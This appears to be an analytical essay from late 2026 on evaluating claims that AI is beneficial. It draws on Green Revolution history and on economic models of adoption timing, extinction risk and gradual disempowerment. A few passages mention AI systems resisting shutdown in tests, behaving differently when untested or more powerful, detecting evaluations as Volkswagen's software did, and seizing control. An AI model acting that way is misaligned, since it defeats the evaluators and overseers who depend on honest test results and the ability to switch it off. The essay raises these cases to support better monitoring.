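Sometimes people notice a harm but depend too much on its cause to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that dependence on AI could slowly remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens needs them to be productive and cooperative. If AI did most of the work, the government could tax AI profits instead and would lose less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that some states with other sources of income, such as oil, already respond less to their citizens' needs.

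Nobody has to intend this outcome. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to a rival whose AI decides faster. A country that limits AI may fall behind its neighbours. The firms that gain can then use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes new limits harder to pass. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, even if people grew richer.

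This is an argument about incentives, and so far there is little direct evidence for or against it. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. A lasting fall in that share would fit their argument, but it could have other causes. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. A more practical test of dependence would be to switch the AI off for a while. A tax office that can work for a week without AI can still change its supplier or return to older methods. If switching it off became too disruptive to attempt, that would also be a sign of dependence.

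Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict, with each loss of influence leading to the next and no one pushing back. Jedlička expects people to organise against changes that threaten them, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that people would have to resist through politics and culture, which the same economic pressures would be weakening. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, object instead that even artificial general intelligence would not necessarily allow a bureaucracy to truly do without people.

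Jedlička is right that people rarely accept large losses quietly, but their resistance does not always reduce the harm. Punjab's farmers organised to keep cheap electricity for the pumps that were emptying their aquifer. Whether conflict would prevent gradual disempowerment depends partly on whether the people who lose from AI are better organised than those who rely on it.

### The cost of checking

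Some harms from AI are easy to miss because each is small and falls on someone other than the user. AI can write a complaint or a piece of code in seconds, but another person may need half an hour to check it.

Such a harm appeared at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where code review became the bottleneck. For every 100 pull requests that developers used to submit, they now submitted 300, and the number that went without human review rose from 11 to 96. The average reviewer looked at about 50 percent more pull requests than before but commented on only about 8 percent more. The harm was therefore partly extra reading and partly code that no colleague had examined. It may still turn out to be small, because developers did not have to reverse a larger share of the changes.

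This company can count its unreviewed code and hire more reviewers. The extra work is harder to notice when it falls on an outside organisation. Suppose 10,000 people each send a public office one AI-written request a year, and each request takes 20 minutes to check. The office needs about 3,300 extra hours, or two more full-time employees, but no sender has caused more than 20 minutes of work. Some of those requests may be beneficial, since AI helps people who could not have written a good complaint themselves. The office could record how long staff spend on requests and how many are justified. If the hours rise much faster than the number of justified requests, AI is probably adding more work than help.

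### If people could not regain control

People could eventually measure the damage from each of these harms and try to repair it, but that might be impossible if they lost control of AI altogether. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of control, while other researchers worry that AI systems with harmful goals could seize power suddenly. If people lost control permanently, there might be no later evaluation, or nobody able to act on one.

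A run of good years is also weak evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Suppose the chance of permanently losing control of AI is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent a year, and both seem equally likely at first. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90 percent at the higher risk and 99 percent at the lower one. Ten such years should therefore reduce the probability of the higher risk only from 50 percent to 48 percent. Yet at 1 percent a year, the chance of losing control within fifty years is about 40 percent.

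When farm wells ran dry in one district, people in other districts could learn from the failure. With AI, people would have to learn from smaller failures, such as a system that resists being switched off in a test or a company that cannot withdraw a faulty product. These warnings are useful, but passing a test gives only limited reassurance, because a system might behave differently when it has more power or can tell that nobody is testing it.

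In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect people to have more time to respond. They consider AI transformative, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what it can do. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), where they rejected the habit of treating it like a separate species.

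If they are right, a sudden loss of control is less likely and people have a better chance of correcting mistakes. But slow change offers little protection against gradual disempowerment, which is slow anyway. Extra time also helps only if people act on warnings, and Punjab made pumping free long after the first official ones. The argument is also weaker for AI research, because an AI company can change its own methods without waiting for hospitals or schools. Kapoor and colleagues want more evidence on whether AI could improve itself in this way.

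### Where the comparison with crops fails

Unlike the new seeds, which farmers could save and any scientist could test, most leading AI models belong to private companies, which decide who may study them. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but took more than a year to publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal. Secrecy makes late harm more likely because fewer outsiders can look for it. Ownership can also make harm easier to correct. Nobody could have recalled dwarf wheat, but a company can change or withdraw a model for all its customers at once, although it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

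AI is also spreading faster than the new crops did in most places. Modern varieties took until 2000 to cover about 63 percent of the developing world's crop area. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of American workers were using AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release. Dwarf wheat spread about as fast in Pakistan, but that was one crop in one country. Fast adoption makes late harm larger. If a harm takes ten years to appear, a technology that gains 2 percent of the population each year will have a fifth of people using it by then, while one that gains half the population in three years will have at least half of people using it.

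One AI model can help to diagnose patients, mark homework and write software, whereas wheat seed affected farming directly and other work mainly through prices and wages. A hidden fault in the model could therefore cause damage in many places at once, much as a new disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every farmer grows the same variety. A wide range of uses also gives people more chances to notice a fault, but this helps schools and software companies only if a hospital that finds one tells them.

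AI models also change after release. A wheat variety stays much the same from year to year, so a study of its effects remains relevant for a long time. By the time researchers have measured a slow harm from AI, companies may have replaced the model that caused it, which makes the evidence easier to dismiss. The Turkish students used a model from 2023, and the Polish doctors used a system from 2021. But frequent changes also allow quick repairs. In the Turkish experiment, giving the model different instructions removed most of the harm to learning.

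The clearest advantage in tracking AI's effects is that its use leaves records. During the Green Revolution, officials in North Arcot greatly overestimated how much of the new rice farmers were growing. AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used such data from Anthropic to separate occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks from those where it mostly helps people. These records could reveal growing dependence years before it causes visible damage. However, they do not show whether a doctor can still find an adenoma unaided or whether a student has learned any algebra. Researchers would need to link the records to data on test results, careers and health to find that out, and the companies decide how much of their data to share.

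## How should a claim that AI is beneficial be evaluated before the late effects are known?

Nobody can yet measure AI's late harms, but governments and firms have to decide now how fast to adopt it. Waiting gives them time to discover a harm while they can still avoid it, but they lose whatever good AI would have done in the meantime. Researchers who have modelled this choice reach very different answers, mostly because they make different assumptions about how people learn, what they can undo and whose lives count.

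### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then.

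A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from a disaster. That loss depends on how likely a disaster is to strike soon, how likely the sector is to be stuck with the technology, and how much it would then lose. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. In the paper's example, the chance that the technology is dangerous starts at 20 percent, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

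The example also assumes that half the sectors could not switch back and that the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 percent, almost 60. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters little when so much growth lies ahead. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement favours earlier adoption instead.

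Firms left to themselves would adopt a transformative technology too early, because they ignore damage that falls on others. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or creating a "sandbox" in which low-risk sectors may use it freely while high-risk sectors wait.

Much of the recommended delay comes from the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses almost nothing at first. By the paper's formula, no sector should use the slower-improving version for about 18 years. The assumption of no initial advantage fits AI poorly, because AI already writes most of the code at some companies. Another assumption is that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology.

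### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover a harm only through use. Suppose a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 45 percent chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 10 − 13.5, or −3.5. By the end of that period, people know whether it is harmful. They stop if it is and otherwise gain another 10, so the 55 percent chance that it is harmless adds 5.5 to the expected value. Trying the technology therefore has an expected value of +2 overall, despite the expected loss in the first period.

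If people could not stop using the technology, two periods of use would be worth −7, so they should not adopt it. With a 30 percent chance of harm instead, they should start with some users and extend it to the rest only if no harm appears. So even in Gans's model, a gradual start is best when adoption is irreversible and the risk is moderate.

The argument for trying a technology early works only if the harm shows up early. Neither wide use nor waiting could have revealed the diabetes risk in the 1970s, because the risk could appear only in men who had grown up on the new diet. Delaying the new seeds by ten years would have cost developing countries $83 trillion, by Gollin and colleagues' estimate, and researchers would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

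Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning, including learning about side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. They propose that a regulator cap how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period and reset the cap as evidence comes in. They prove that when the firm is more willing to take risks than society is and may know more than the regulator, no other rule gives society a better worst-case result.

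Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, since stronger systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a lot. That judgement is reasonable for harms that appear quickly, but three years is too short to say much about slow ones. A speed limit also works only if people look for evidence of harm and act on it. Punjab had decades to learn from using Green Revolution methods, but its farmers kept pumping groundwater.

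### A risk that leaves no second chance

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the outcome. In its model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. How long people should keep using AI depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer, which is the elasticity in the Ramsey formula. The table assumes a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction.

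| Elasticity | Years of AI growth | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

Jones calculated the results for 1, 2 and 3. The row for 1.25 applies his formula to the value that Freeman and Groom recommend to the British Treasury. Few people who accept 1.25 for judging a railway would accept a 13 percent chance of extinction to become almost four times as rich, which is a reason not to apply the same value to AI without thought.

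Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1 percent risk of death is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 percent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain from AI. A 2 percent risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent, so they should not use AI at all, for every elasticity in the table. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", yet whether Americans should use AI depends on which one is right.

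In a second version, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. With an elasticity of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and only 7.1 percent for unlimited consumption, because extra wealth soon adds very little to their lives. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk with 10 percent growth would rise to 29 percent, because longer lives do not lose value as extra money does, and they directly offset the lives at risk.

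The model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though Jones acknowledges that many would disagree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. Amodei heads an AI company and so has an interest in that view, but Jones similarly notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk.

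### How long to wait for safety

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) studies how long to delay launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could raise this to 1,400 by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, launching it immediately would lengthen the average remaining life unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 percent if people could expect only 60 more years with superintelligence.

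Waiting makes sense while safety research is reducing the risk of catastrophe quickly enough. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* models a population in which about one person in forty dies each year. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, another year's delay is worth it only if it cuts that risk by about two percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in the model is eight months for a starting risk of 20 percent and nine years for 50 percent. Discounting later years of life at 3 percent a year lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11 years.

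Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can test the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing, often for months or a few years, before using it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret military programmes or become permanent. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about later generations could accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003. He also expects older people to favour speed, because they have less time to wait. In *Full speed ahead*, however, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

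| Assumption | Favours waiting | Favours speed |
|---|---|---|
| How people discover harm | Through time or laboratory tests | Only through wide use |
| Reversibility | Users cannot go back | Users can stop at once |
| Value of extra wealth | Falls quickly | Falls slowly |
| AI's effect on lifespan | Small | Very large |
| Whose lives count | Later generations too | Only people alive now |
| Safety research | Steadily reduces a high risk | Achieves little, or finishes soon |

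Data could eventually settle some of these questions, but whose lives count is a moral question, and somebody also has to choose the assumptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for developers to slow down improving AI so that work on its risks could keep up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, but he doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. The same doubt applies when a company judges the benefits of its own AI.

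### What a claim should state

A claim that AI is beneficial should be specific enough for someone else to check and, if necessary, overturn. The table lists what such a claim should contain, with an example that an evaluator could have written in 1970 about dwarf wheat in Punjab.

| The claim states | Example from 1970 |
|---|---|
| The outcome | Household income after farming costs |
| The people | Farmers and labourers in Punjab |
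| The comparison | Older seed with the same rain and grain prices |
| The date | Harvests up to 1970 |
| The effects left out | Health, and farmers in other states |
| Stocks as well as flows | Water depth in 200 wells, measured every June |
| Results by group | Landless, small farms, large farms |
| Other discount rates and weights | Results at 2 and 7 percent, and with poorer households' money counting double |
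| What would reverse it | The water table falling by half a metre a year for five years |
| The next review | 1975 |

An honest evaluator could have filled in every row at the time. The claim would have been favourable, and by the 1980s someone would probably have had to reconsider it publicly because of the well measurements. That might not have changed the policy, since Johl's warnings did not. But officials would have found a condition they had accepted in advance harder to ignore than a new committee report.

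The evaluator should choose the goal before seeing the results. Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026) asks citizens to choose among the fastest possible growth, fast growth without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment, and the best protection against the worst outcome. It argues that productivity growth of 5 or 6 percent a year would "clearly outweigh the costs" because rich countries can now absorb the disruption. That claim could be tested if it specified how large a rise in long-term unemployment would prove it wrong.

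### Arranging to find out

Researchers can collect some of the evidence only if people plan for it, because once everyone uses a technology, there are no non-users to compare them with. A *staggered rollout*, in which some groups get the technology later than others, preserves a comparison for a while. If officials choose the order at random, the early groups should not differ systematically from the late ones. A staggered rollout also eases Collingridge's dilemma, because people can learn about the technology before most of them depend on it.

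From 1986, The Gambia introduced the hepatitis B vaccine in one area after another over about four years. The vaccine protects against a virus that can cause liver cancer decades later. Health teams could not have reached the whole country at once, so making some areas wait did little harm. Researchers could then follow some 120,000 children, about half of them vaccinated, for thirty years or more to see who developed cancer.

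A staggered rollout cannot measure effects that reach everybody. If AI lowers the price of software or floods public offices with requests, groups without AI are affected too, just as farmers without the new seeds faced lower grain prices. People in the late group may also use AI privately.

Some AI tools are easier to test by randomising tasks than by randomising people. In early 2025 the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and chose at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had saved them about 20 percent of their time. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to keep running such trials instead of asking people whether AI helps them.

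To measure slow effects on skill, health and careers, researchers need *cohorts*, groups of people they follow for many years. British researchers have followed more than 5,000 people born in one week of March 1946, who turned 80 this year. The study began as an inquiry into maternity care and the cost of having children, and later produced evidence on heart disease and ageing that nobody in 1946 had planned to collect. A cohort for AI could include students and young workers with very different access to it.

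Outsiders also need data that companies would not choose to publish. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, so insurance researchers could check Waymo's safety claims. In the European Union, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. AI companies could give researchers similar access to records of how people use their models, with privacy safeguards. A regulator or an independent body should decide who gets access, because a company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid critical ones.

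Identifying a harm does not ensure that the people harmed will be compensated. A company that expects to be liable for late harm has a reason to look for it early, but it may no longer have the money when the harm appears. The American asbestos maker Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people who had fallen ill decades after breathing in the fibres. By the mid-1990s, the trust that took over its debts was paying claimants a tenth of what their claims were worth.

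One remedy is to collect money for repairs before any harm occurs. Under a 1977 American law, a coal company must post a bond before it opens a surface mine, and can lose the bond if it does not restore the land. This works well when the repair is well understood. Setting a bond for lost skill or weaker institutions would be much harder, and a court might never establish which company's model had caused them. Strict liability can also discourage useful inventions. Gans cites research that found a 35 percent fall in patents on medical implants after a possible extension of liability. For harms that nobody can trace to one company, a small levy on AI sales, paid into a common fund, would probably work better than lawsuits.

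### Do AI coding tools benefit society?

The claim that AI coding tools benefit society is too vague to test. "Society" includes programmers, their employers, the people who use the software, and people who wanted programming jobs but did not get them. The benefit could be more code, more finished software, or better lives for the software's users.

The measured gains from AI coding tools shrink as the measure moves from code to users. Code changes rose by about 50 percent at one company and software releases by about 30 percent in a larger group, but the total use of new apps did not grow. Employers probably gain more from the tools than they spend on them, but it is unclear how much the tools have contributed to the shortage of entry-level jobs.

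These are all flows. The stocks are the quality of the accumulated code, the number of people who understand it, and the skill of the next generation of programmers. Hardly anyone has measured how these stocks are changing.

A break-even calculation can show how much the missing measurements matter. Suppose the tools bring a net gain of $10,000 per programmer in each of the next ten years, and that poorly understood code and a shortage of experienced engineers then impose costs for twenty years. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the late costs would outweigh the gains if they exceeded about $6,700 per programmer a year. At 7 percent, they would have to exceed about $13,000. If they came to $10,000 a year, the tools would therefore show a net loss at 2 percent but a net benefit at 7 percent.

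Distributional weights could also reverse the verdict. Suppose firms and established programmers gain 100 in total, while young people who earn half as much lose 60. The unweighted total is +40. With an elasticity of marginal utility of 1.25, the young people's losses count 2.4 times as much, so the total becomes −43. The real losses may be much smaller than 60, or zero, but anyone who claims that AI benefits society has to state what losses they assume.

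The evidence in December 2026 permits a verdict along these lines:

> Up to mid-2026, programmers who used AI coding tools wrote more code than they would have without them, and probably finished somewhat more software. Their employers probably gained. There is no good evidence yet that people who use software gained, or that the tools made young people looking for programming jobs better or worse off. If we count only these effects and weight everyone's money equally, the tools have probably brought a modest net benefit so far. This verdict leaves out security flaws, criminal uses, lost skill and the future cost of maintaining the code, so it does not extend to the 2030s. It should be reversed if the extra cost of maintaining code from 2025 and 2026 exceeds the savings. It should also be reversed if people who turned 22 in 2023 earn at least 10 percent less at 27 than earlier cohorts did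 and researchers can trace most of the gap to these tools. The next review is due in December 2027, and the first earnings results are due in 2028.

The 10 percent threshold is a judgement, and someone else might choose 5, but fixing the number before the results arrive matters more than which number is chosen. The verdict is much narrower than the original claim, but an employer deciding whether to buy the tools could act on it today because the evidence about employers is the strongest.

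### Is this too much to ask?

Defenders of AI could object, correctly, that nobody demanded this kind of evaluation for electricity, the internet or dwarf wheat. But regulators demand more of new medicines, which need trials before sale and monitoring for side effects afterwards. This procedure is less demanding because it limits what people can claim about AI without stopping anyone from using it. The effort should also depend on what is at stake. A spelling checker that users can switch off does not need a thirty-year cohort study, but a system that half of all schools are about to adopt might. Critics of AI should meet the same standard, so anyone who says that AI is destroying young people's careers should also give a comparison, a date and a finding that would change the verdict.

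A more serious difficulty is that people manipulate indicators once the results have consequences. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Some AI models can also detect when someone is testing them. Volkswagen's cheating came to light after university researchers measured the exhaust of cars on ordinary roads. Evaluators can likewise test AI in normal use, without warning, and can compare several indicators that are hard to manipulate together. For example, splitting code changes into smaller ones increases the number of changes but not the number of programs people use. Some manipulation will still succeed, especially where the company being judged controls the data.

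Evaluators also cannot choose an indicator for a harm that nobody has imagined, but studying history may help them imagine more harms. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where 12 business leaders, policymakers and technologists studied the effects of earlier technologies before discussing how AI might lead to a good future. The organisers thought the history widened the discussion, but they did not design the workshop to test this.

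Keeping broad records is a more dependable safeguard than trying to imagine future harms. Sekhri and Shastry found the link between new crops and diabetes using household surveys that asked about many illnesses and district seed records that officials made in the 1960s without diabetes in mind. They could make the connection only because both sets of records had survived. This is a reason to keep dated records of which schools, hospitals and firms adopted which AI systems, even before anyone knows what to look for in them.
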